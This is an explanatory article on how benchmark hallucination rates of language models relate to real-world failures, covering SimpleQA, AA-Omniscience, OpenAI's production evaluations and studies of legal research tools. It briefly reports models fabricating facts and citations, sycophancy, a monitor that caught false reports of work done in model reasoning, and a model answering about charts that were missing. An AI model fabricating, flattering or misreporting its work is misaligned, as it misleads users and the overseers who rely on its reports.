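# Comparing Benchmark Hallucination Rates with Failure Rates in Real Use

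## What hallucination rates and incident counts measure

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that an AI model presents as fact. The term is used mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers and independent testing firms publish figures for how often these models hallucinate on set questions. Courts, journals, hospitals and newsrooms instead record cases in which someone noticed a hallucination in a finished document.

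A benchmark hallucination rate is the percentage of outputs in a fixed set that contain hallucinations. A count of court cases can't be converted into a similar rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI over the same period. This difference affects whether benchmark rates can forecast the number of recorded cases, as readers often assume they do.

### Hallucinations and fabrications

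OpenAI describes hallucinations as plausible but false statements. In an example from its *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the researchers asked a widely used chatbot about Adam Tauman Kalai, a member of their team. The chatbot gave three different titles for his doctoral dissertation and three different dates for his birthday, all of them wrong.

The wrong birthdays and the wrong titles are both hallucinations. The titles are also fabrications, a narrower class in which the model invents something checkable, such as a court case, a reference or a quotation. A fabrication is fairly easy to prove, since a reader can search for the dissertation or the case and find that it does not exist. A real case that a model describes wrongly takes more work to catch, because someone has to read it.

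Testers can check a statement against the world or against a text that the user supplied, and the two checks sometimes give different results. Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a company report that has the wrong founding date. If the summary repeats the date, it is faithful to the report but false. If the model substitutes the correct date from its training data without saying so, the summary is true but unsupported by the report. OpenAI's definition requires a hallucination to be false, so it would include the repeated error but not the correction. A test of faithfulness to the source would count the correction as a hallucination and pass the repeated error.

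OpenAI traces many hallucinations to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Spelling and closing brackets follow consistent patterns, and errors there disappear as models grow. Birthdays follow no such pattern, and a model that has not learned a person's birthday can still produce a plausible date. A model's hallucination rate therefore depends on how many rare and arbitrary facts the questions call for, and a tester can raise or lower it by choosing other questions.

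### Rates, counts and units

A benchmark rate is the share of outputs that graders judge to contain a hallucination on a fixed set of test prompts. A field rate is the share of real outputs or documents that contain one, measured on a sample of known size. For example, checking every reference in 500 randomly chosen published papers would produce a field rate. An incident count is the number of failures that someone noticed and recorded. It has no denominator, because the total number of uses, claims or documents is unknown.

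Even when errors are counted against a denominator, the rate depends on the unit being counted. If a model gets 1% of its individual claims wrong and the errors are independent, about 18% of its 20-claim reports (1 − 0.99²⁰) will contain at least one error. A developer could therefore correctly publish a 1% error rate for a model whose customers find errors in 18% of reports.

### How the tests work

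The most widely quoted tests, such as OpenAI's SimpleQA and Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience, consist of short factual questions that a model has to answer from memory. Artificial Analysis is a firm that tests AI models independently of their developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how the firm built the original set of 6,000 questions. An automated system drew facts from authoritative publications on 42 topics across business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. It turned each fact into a question with a short, exact answer, then revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous or too easy. The firm tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard.

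A model takes the test without a search engine or documents. It is told to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second AI model then sorts each response into one of four categories. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and saying it is unsure counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, whose verdicts agreed with human graders more closely than those of the other models they tried.

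The test is somewhat relevant to real use because Jackson and colleagues picked fields that together account for 44% of US wages and in which use of language models is growing. But covering the same topics as real work makes a test less representative than using the same questions would, and the difficulty filter removes many of the easy questions that ordinary users presumably ask. Jackson and colleagues warn that their grouping of models into more and less reliable types may not hold on easier or harder question sets.

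In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 1.1 of its test, which drops the questions that models had largely mastered and those that the firm had made public, and adds new ones. The current set has 3,000 private questions, and each model answers them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Most models score lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes to the change of questions and not to any decline in the models. The same page reports that scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models, which is some evidence that developers had not raised their models' scores by training them on the published questions.

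In tests of faithfulness to a source, the tester supplies a document, asks for a summary or an answer based on it, and checks each statement in the output against the document. The result is usually the share of summaries that contain at least one unsupported statement. These tests can also cover professional work. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. This version has 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas. Graders compare each finished piece of work with the task's source documents and give no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. The score is a pass rate, and hallucinations are one of several causes of failure.

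A few developers also test on prompts sampled from production traffic, meaning the conversations that real users have with a released model.

### How the denominator changes the figure

AA-Omniscience has an unusual denominator. Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partially correct ones, *i* for incorrect ones and *a* for abstentions. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

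*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

Correct answers do not appear in it. The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and it gives the share of those on which the model produced a wrong answer when it could have given a partial one or abstained. To get wrong answers as a share of all questions, one multiplies the rate by the share of questions not answered correctly:

wrong answers among all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

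In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% at maximum effort, the setting that lets the model do the most reasoning before it answers. That rate is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all the questions. The firm ranks Astra's accuracy second only to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it should be above the 66% that the firm lists for Claude Opus 5.5. If so, Astra did not answer correctly on at most 34% of the questions. Since 59% of 34% is 20%, it gave wrong answers to no more than about a fifth of a deliberately hard set of questions.

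Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The share of all questions that a model got wrong can be calculated from any two of the three figures (accuracy, hallucination rate, net score). The table covers several models, and its entries marked "about" and entire last column were calculated this way. The 2025 question set differs from version 1.1, so comparisons are reliable only within one set.

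| Model and question set | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (share of questions not answered correctly) | Wrong answers (share of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort, 2025 set | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4, 2025 set | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 set | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort, version 1.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort, version 1.1 | at least 66% | 59% | at most 20% |
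| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort, version 1.1 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |

Claude Fable 5.1 is very accurate but has a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. It answers most of the questions correctly and usually gives a wrong answer to the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had a much lower hallucination rate in 2025 but answered only 16% of its questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon does well on both measures. It is somewhat less accurate than Fable 5.1 but makes less than a quarter as many errors.

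Which denominator is better depends on the use. The hallucination rate isolates how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, which is useful to developers who want to change that behaviour. The share of all questions answered wrongly is closer to what matters to someone who asks the model many questions. The two can move in opposite directions as accuracy rises. A model that answers 50 questions in 100 correctly, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25 has a hallucination rate of 50%. If its successor answers 80 correctly, gets 14 wrong and abstains on 6, the hallucination rate rises to 70% while the number of wrong answers falls by almost half.

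The hallucination rate and the total number of errors sometimes fall together. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that, on the older question set, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. GPT-6 Astra missed fewer questions and answered a smaller share of those wrongly, so it must have made fewer errors in total. The 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse in the autumn, because the questions changed between the two measurements.

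Even specialist coverage can mix up the denominators. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those figures can't both be right under the article's definition, because correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142%. They are consistent under Artificial Analysis's own formula, which divides incorrect answers by all questions the model didn't answer correctly. Incorrect answers are then 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions, and subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the net score of 13 that the article reports.

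### Accuracy and abstention

Accuracy alone gives little idea of how many false statements a model makes, because a model that doesn't answer a question correctly may have either given a wrong answer or abstained. OpenAI illustrates this with SimpleQA results for two of its 2025 models. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
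|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it makes nearly three times as many errors because it answers almost every question. The last row shows that when gpt-5-thinking-mini does answer one of these questions, it is still wrong more than half the time. Most of its advantage comes from answering less often, so a user who saw only the answers would find a gap much smaller than threefold.

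OpenAI argues that ordinary scoring encourages models to guess. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, a model can only gain by guessing. For example, a model that does not know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it guesses at random and no chance if it abstains. OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty, and doing so in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because a few specialised tests would have little effect beside hundreds that reward guessing.

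The net score on AA-Omniscience follows this principle. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so answering with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, which is positive only when *q* is above one half. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model which abstained on every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested in 2025. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions. Even so, a low hallucination rate can result from broad knowledge or from frequent abstention, and users may not put up with frequent abstention for long. The AA-Omniscience instructions tell the model that no answer is better than a wrong one, but presumably few users begin a request that way.

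### From model error to recorded incident

Several things have to happen before a model's error becomes an entry in a public record. Someone has to use the model for a real document, the output has to contain a hallucination, the people who check the document have to miss it, and somebody has to discover the failure later and report it. As a formula:

incidents = uses × error rate × survival rate × reporting rate.

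Here "uses" is the number of documents produced with the model's help in a given period. The error rate is the share of those documents where the model's output contains a hallucination. The survival rate is the share of model errors that remain in the finished document after human checking. The reporting rate is the share of failures in finished documents that appear in a public record. For simplicity, we assume that each faulty document contains one error.

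The table shows an example with invented numbers. In the second year, the developer has halved the error rate. The last two columns show alternative versions of that year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, with more use | Year 2, with more reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents written with AI | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Documents with a model error | 40,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
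| Survival rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in finished documents | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 300 | 300 |

Recorded incidents rise from 200 to 300 in both versions, although the model has become half as likely to produce a faulty document. In the middle column, the model handles three times as many documents, so the number of faulty ones rises from 4,000 to 6,000. In the last column, use stays flat and the number of faulty documents falls by half, but people have become three times as likely to report what they find, perhaps because someone has set up a public database. The rise in recorded incidents alone therefore doesn't show whether the number of faulty documents grew or shrank.

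The factors may also influence one another. If users learn that a model rarely errs, they may check its work less carefully, and the survival rate would rise as the error rate falls. Some kinds of error are also more likely than others to get through each stage. An opposing lawyer can expose an invented precedent with one search, while a subtle misreading of a real one may never be discovered. A collection of incidents could therefore consist largely of fabrications even if models more often made other kinds of error. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when observed cases differ systematically from unobserved ones.

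The error rate in the formula is the rate in real use. Using a benchmark rate instead assumes that people's real requests resemble the test prompts and that the model works under similar conditions. AA-Omniscience differs from everyday use in several ways. Its questions are unusually hard and the model cannot search the web, which should raise the rate, but the instruction to abstain when unsure should lower it.

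### Three views of the relationship

Some people consider benchmark hallucination rates a fair guide to real use. They expect a model that hallucinates less on a good test to hallucinate less for its users too, especially when the test prompts come from production traffic. Others think published rates understate failure, because real tasks include difficulties that the tests leave out.

The remaining view is that incident counts reflect people's behavior more than the models' performance. A rise in court cases with invented precedents, for instance, could come from more lawyers using chatbots, fewer of them checking the output, or judges looking harder for errors. Someone can accept this view whether or not they think the benchmarks are sound.

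## The view that benchmark rates are a fair guide to real use

The best evidence for this view comes from tests in which a developer samples prompts from production traffic, has an old model and a new one answer them, and compares their errors. If models that do better on a public benchmark also make fewer errors on these prompts, customers can use the benchmark to choose between models, even though its questions are very different from their own.

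Benchmark hallucination rates may be a fair guide to real use, because a model that makes up birthdays on a benchmark will probably also make up tax thresholds or drug doses for users. Training it to answer "I don't know" instead should reduce both kinds of error.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a related result on sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. On a fixed set of prompts resembling production traffic, GPT-5's fast version scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the older GPT-4o, a drop of 64%. When OpenAI compared the two models in live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI calls the live figures preliminary, and sycophancy is not hallucination, but the result shows that a fixed test can predict the direction and rough size of a change in real use.

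### How OpenAI grades answers to real prompts

To measure hallucinations, OpenAI ran its models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access extracted factual claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI published the share of claims with any error and the share of responses with at least one major error.

OpenAI describes the steps in detail only for a companion test, which uses prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact (detailed answers about things and concepts) and FActScore (biographies of notable people). OpenAI's o3 model lists every factual claim in a response that is relevant to the prompt. OpenAI groups the claims into batches of ten and gives each batch to another instance of o3, along with the original prompt and response. That instance searches the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure. The production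 grader presumably works much the same way.

OpenAI also had people judge the claims that the production grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. That is a weak result if errors are rare. If 10% of claims are false, a grader that passed every claim would agree with a perfect human checker 90% of the time. The comparison is rough, because human checkers make mistakes and OpenAI does not report what share of the sampled claims were false.

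OpenAI responds that it inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch real errors people had missed. This is plausible, since a model can search for every claim without fatigue. The finding also means that human graders would have produced lower error rates. But the people judged only claims the grader had extracted, so the check could not reveal errors in statements the grader had skipped.

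An imperfect grader can still rank models correctly. Let *e* be the true share of false claims, *s* the share of false claims that the grader catches, and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly marks as false. The measured rate is then

*s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*),

and the measured difference between two models is (*s* − *f*) × (*e*₁ − *e*₂). As long as *s* is larger than *f* and both are the same for every model, the better model gets the lower measured rate. The ranking can fail if the grader treats models differently, for example by missing more errors in answers that are fluent or full of citations. It can also fail if a developer trains one of the models against a similar grader, because the model may learn to avoid only the errors that this grader notices. OpenAI did use an automated sycophancy score as a training signal for GPT-5, though it does not describe doing the same for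 factual errors.

### The GPT-5 figures beside SimpleQA

GPT-5 launched with two main versions, gpt-5-main for most questions and the slower gpt-5-thinking for harder ones. OpenAI compared them with their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3. The production figures below come from a chart OpenAI published with the system card. The SimpleQA column gives wrong answers as a share of all questions.

| Model | SimpleQA, no web access: wrong answers | Production prompts, browsing on: incorrect claims | Production prompts, browsing on: responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
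|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

gpt-5-thinking is best on every measure of error, and each new model beats the one it replaced. That supports the developers' case. The rest of the order is less stable. o3 is second on SimpleQA, third on incorrect claims and last on responses with a major error. Four models can be paired in six ways. SimpleQA picks the better model in five of the six pairs when the measure is incorrect claims, and in four when it is faulty responses. A random ordering would do at least that well one time in six on the first measure and three times in eight on the second, so four models are too few to prove much.

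The failure on o3 matters more than the counts suggest. O3 and gpt-5-main are only a point apart on SimpleQA, which could be noise, but o3 gave nearly twice as many responses with a major error as gpt-5-main on production prompts. A customer choosing between them by their SimpleQA scores would have had no reason to prefer gpt-5-main.

SimpleQA is also a poor guide to the size of an improvement. gpt-5-thinking made 13% fewer errors than o3 on SimpleQA, but its rate of incorrect claims was 65% lower on production prompts, and it made over 80% fewer errors on the LongFact and FActScore prompts.

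The levels differ even more. GPT-4o got about half the SimpleQA questions wrong, but only about one in eight of its claims on production prompts was incorrect. Much of the gap must come from the difficulty of SimpleQA's questions and from web access, which the models had only on the production prompts. The units also differ, since one rate counts questions and the other counts claims. OpenAI does not offer SimpleQA as an estimate of production error, and it tests on real prompts to get closer to one.

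The published production figure of 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking counts only responses with major errors, so users who care about minor errors will find more faulty answers than it suggests. The model made about 7.5 claims per response, of which 4.5% were incorrect. If errors were independent, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one. The published figure is far lower because it excludes minor errors, and it may also be lower because errors cluster in a few bad responses. Shorter answers can also reduce the rate. gpt-5-main made about 16% fewer claims per response than GPT-4o, which gave it fewer chances to include a major error.

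### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

In December 2025 OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.2 is frontier only for the frontier* that a factuality measure based on real ChatGPT queries "seems like a great idea". Marina Lyubimova's article on the release gives the system card's figures with browsing on. The figures with browsing off come from *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays Mashable's account of OpenAI's documentation. These browsing-off figures are presumably shares of responses, because the one for GPT-5.1 matches the figure OpenAI gave for responses without search.

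| Model | Browsing on: incorrect claims | Browsing on: responses with a major error | Browsing off: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

GPT-5.2 did best in every column. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 without browsing but worse with it. Someone who tested these two older models without web access, as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience do, could therefore have picked the one that erred more in ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI says it trains and tests for both settings because ChatGPT has browsing on by default, while many requests from outside software do not use it. That is a good reason to publish both figures, but it also means that neither one describes a model's reliability in general.

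The figures for GPT-5 itself also changed. In August, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and major errors in 4.8% of its responses. By December, the same model's claim rate had fallen to 1.1% and its response rate had risen to 7.3%. OpenAI warns that it tests the latest versions of older models, so the model may have changed a little, but a change in the measurement is a likelier explanation. A grader that split each answer into many more claims, most of them easy to get right, would lower the share of incorrect claims and could still find faults in more responses. Whatever the cause, readers can only compare models that OpenAI tested together, so they can't build a trend by taking one figure from each system card.

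OpenAI described the improvement in GPT-5.2 in two ways on the same day. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) announced that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, while *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) called the new model "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. Both descriptions are defensible. With search on, the share of answers with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%, or by about 30%. Without search, it fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, or by about 6%.

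The baseline also matters, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 with browsing on. Compared with GPT-5, the new model's share of responses with a major error was about 21% lower. Developers can fairly say that people upgrading want a comparison with the previous model, but a series of such announcements can make progress look steadier than it was.

OpenAI also used a model to sort the prompts by subject. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including legal and regulatory questions, finance and tax, and academic essays. The rate is presumably the share of claims with an error, as it was in the GPT-5 card, so the share of answers with at least one error would be higher.

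### A test that pointed the wrong way

The GPT-5.2 system card also includes a case in which production traffic and a benchmark moved in opposite directions. OpenAI used a monitor to check models' reasoning for deception in traffic from trials before release, counting fabricated facts and citations as deception, along with false reports of work done. The deception rate fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

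GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1 on a test with missing images. OpenAI took questions about charts, removed the charts and checked whether the model answered anyway. When the prompts set strict rules for the output, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of the time and GPT-5.1 34.3%. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 followed the formatting instruction instead of saying that the image was missing. With looser instructions, the rates were 54% and 34.1%. The test isolated a real weakness, but one that was probably rare in ordinary traffic. Someone who knew only these results would have expected GPT-5.2 to make things up more often in real use than GPT-5.1.

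### What the newest figures can support

More recent announcements give less information about ordinary use. OpenAI reportedly advertised 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims for GPT-5.5 Instant on high-stakes prompts. A relative reduction doesn't show how many errors remain, and high-stakes prompts are only part of what people ask.

For the hallucination sections of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI switched to testing models on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and that Astra made substantially fewer than Sol. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates on these prompts should be much higher than in production, so the results are evidence of how the models rank, not of how often they make errors in production. OpenAI separately simulates a model's release on past conversations,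 but its GPT-5.6 card describes the judge used for fabricated facts as having lower precision.

The GPT-5.6 results also cast some doubt on ranking models of different sizes by benchmark error rate. OpenAI found that larger models tended to be more factual on the flagged conversations. On SimpleQA in 2025, however, gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half the questions, gave fewer wrong answers than the full gpt-5-thinking. The even smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano also gave fewer, with 31% wrong and only 11% right. The model generations and prompts differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a low error rate achieved by abstaining on obscure questions may not carry over to requests where a large model can get most of the answers right.

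For its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI chose an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. It gave no scores for competitors' models. The scores in the announcement are the best at any effort setting, and OpenAI notes that its test environment may produce slightly different output from ChatGPT. A typical user might therefore get a different rate even on the same prompts.

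These two figures changed during the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the page that OpenAI first gave 4.2% and 12.2%, then 2% and 9.4%, then the original pair again. Astra stayed well ahead throughout, but its own reported rate fell by about half and rose back within about a day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run, and that the changes were fixes meant to give its best estimate. This is a reasonable explanation of noise, but a few points is a large variation when the rate is 4%.

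Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the Astra system card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate how much of a difference between models could be due to chance.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that Anthropic tests factual hallucination and input hallucination separately. Input hallucination is presumably a false statement about material the user supplied or failed to supply. Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure. Like OpenAI's figures, these results compare one company's models with each other, so they give a customer little help in choosing between Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

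### What would settle the matter

An outside team could test the view directly by grading many models on one random sample of production prompts. OpenAI would have to remove personal details from the prompts or let the team work on its premises. The team would run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at their default settings, with browsing on and then off. Graders would not know which model wrote each answer. Human experts would check some complete answers as well as the extracted claims, to find out what the automated grader skips. The team would then run the same models on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience.

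A team would need about 4,300 responses from each model to distinguish reliably between major-error rates of 5.8% and 7.3%, the December figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5. This makes the standard assumptions of 80% power and a 5% significance level, with separate prompts for each model. Using the same prompts for both would probably reduce the number. Lyubimova puts OpenAI's own test at thousands of prompts, so a large developer could run a test of this size.

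With twenty models instead of four, the rankings would be unlikely to agree by chance. If the public benchmarks ranked most pairs of models in the same order as the outside graders, including pairs from different companies, customers could reasonably use them to choose a model. If the agreement held only between a model and its predecessor, the benchmarks would still help developers track progress but would be a poor basis for buying. In either case, customers would need the rates from the production sample to know how often a model errs.

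## The view that published rates understate failures in use

Companies that sell AI tools usually design their own tests, decide what counts as an error and choose which results to publish. Outside auditors who tried such tools on customers' tasks have often found far more errors than a buyer would expect from the sellers' statements. People who hold this view conclude that the published error rates are too low because sellers test easier work or count fewer kinds of mistakes.

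Legal research tools illustrate why such a gap is likely. To answer a lawyer's question, a tool usually has to find the right cases, notice which ones later courts have overruled and describe them correctly, and it can fail at any step. A seller who counts only invented cases will miss most of these failures, but reporting the opposite of what a real case decided can hurt a client as badly as citing an invented one.

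### What the legal research companies promised

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both began selling AI research tools in late 2023. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database of legal documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which can then base its answer on those documents instead of relying on what it learned in training.

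LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext wrote that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, said in an interview that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

These promises are narrower than they sound. By "linked", LexisNexis meant that users can click from the citation to a real document. Dahn also said that his team did not often see a made-up case name or statute, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Both companies were therefore talking mainly about fabrications. A lawyer who read "hallucination-free" could easily have expected correct answers too.

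### How researchers tested the tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The team, from Stanford and Yale, registered the questions publicly beforehand, so it could not pick them after seeing which ones the tools got wrong.

Of the 202 questions, 80 covered general legal research, including bar exam problems and the holdings of cases. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, for example because courts in different regions disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these 22 asked for support for charging a pedestrian with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached solar panels.

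The researchers pasted each question into the product and graded the answer by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support the claim. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers that cited nothing for their key claims. A fourth person, working only from the written rules, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

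The table shows the results as shares of all questions. The fourth column is calculated from the first three and leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% | 175 |

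Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of questions, but only because Ask Practical Law AI gave so few complete answers. Almost half of its complete answers were wrong or cited the wrong source.

Magesh and colleagues point out that Westlaw's longer answers gave it more chances to make a mistake. If Westlaw had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 26% of its responses would have contained one. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 17% and Westlaw's 33%.

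Few of the mistakes the researchers describe involve invented cases. Westlaw's tool generated a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. Several of its answers gave the opposite of what a court had held. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. A lawyer who clicked on that citation would have found a real decision and had to read it to discover the problem.

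Westlaw's tool also sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. The researchers suspect that the software removed citations to cases Westlaw had flagged as overruled but kept the sentences that relied on those cases. If so, a feature meant to prevent bad citations also removed the evidence a lawyer needed to catch the error.

### The companies' objections

When the researchers first published their results in May 2024, the only Thomson Reuters product they had tested was Ask Practical Law AI. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, the executive in charge of the product reasonably objected that it draws on practice guides and isn't meant for researching cases and statutes. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the right product, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Once the company provided access, the team ran the same questions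 on it. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool gave more accurate answers than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated on twice as many questions.

Dahn then replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed approximately 90% accuracy. Those tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled their disagreements. Dahn suggested that the researchers had asked kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

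Incomplete answers can't explain the whole difference between 90% and 42%. Even if Thomson Reuters had counted every incomplete answer as accurate, Westlaw's score on the researchers' questions would have been only 67%. The rest of the difference must come from the choice of questions, the definition of an error, changes to the product or chance. With 202 questions, chance could move the score by about 7 points either way.

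The odd questions don't seem to be the cause. The tools were most accurate on those with a false premise, and Magesh and colleagues found lower accuracy on the kinds of question lawyers ask more often. Dahn could still be right that customers ask easier questions within each category, but readers can't tell because his post gives no examples of the company's questions and doesn't define accuracy.

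Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis' chief product officer, objected to the study's definition of hallucination. He told LawSites that it was broader than the company's, that LexisNexis' own analysis had found a much lower rate, and that an upgrade released in late April had addressed many of the problems. LexisNexis nevertheless used the results in its marketing. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised that its tool gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of its competitor's. The competitor's tool was Ask Practical Law AI, which Thomson Reuters said was unsuitable for the test.

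The researchers defend the wider definition with an extreme example. A tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would give only real citations, so by the narrow definition it would never hallucinate. This is a good argument for counting citations that don't support their claims as errors. But a customer also needs to know how many errors of each kind a tool makes, since these citations are harder to catch.

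*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) shows how much a hallucination rate can depend on the definition used. The study analyzed eight legal research systems built from published components, none of them a commercial product. On questions about the European Union's data protection law, 36.2% of the answers from one GPT-5 system contained at least one claim that the evidence either contradicted or did not support. Counting only contradicted claims reduced the figure to 5.3%. The exact gap is uncertain, because some of the study's other results show a higher rate under the narrower definition, which should be impossible. Still, a seller and an auditor could honestly report very different rates for the same answers.

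Magesh and colleagues also say that they did not try to estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use. They chose difficult questions to find out whether RAG had solved the problem, as the companies claimed. Only the companies know what customers ask, and those questions may change with what customers hear about the tools' reliability. The 17% and 33% figures are therefore poor estimates of the everyday rate, though they are good evidence against "hallucination-free" and "nearly zero" if lawyers take those words to cover false statements about real cases.

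### Newer tests of legal tools

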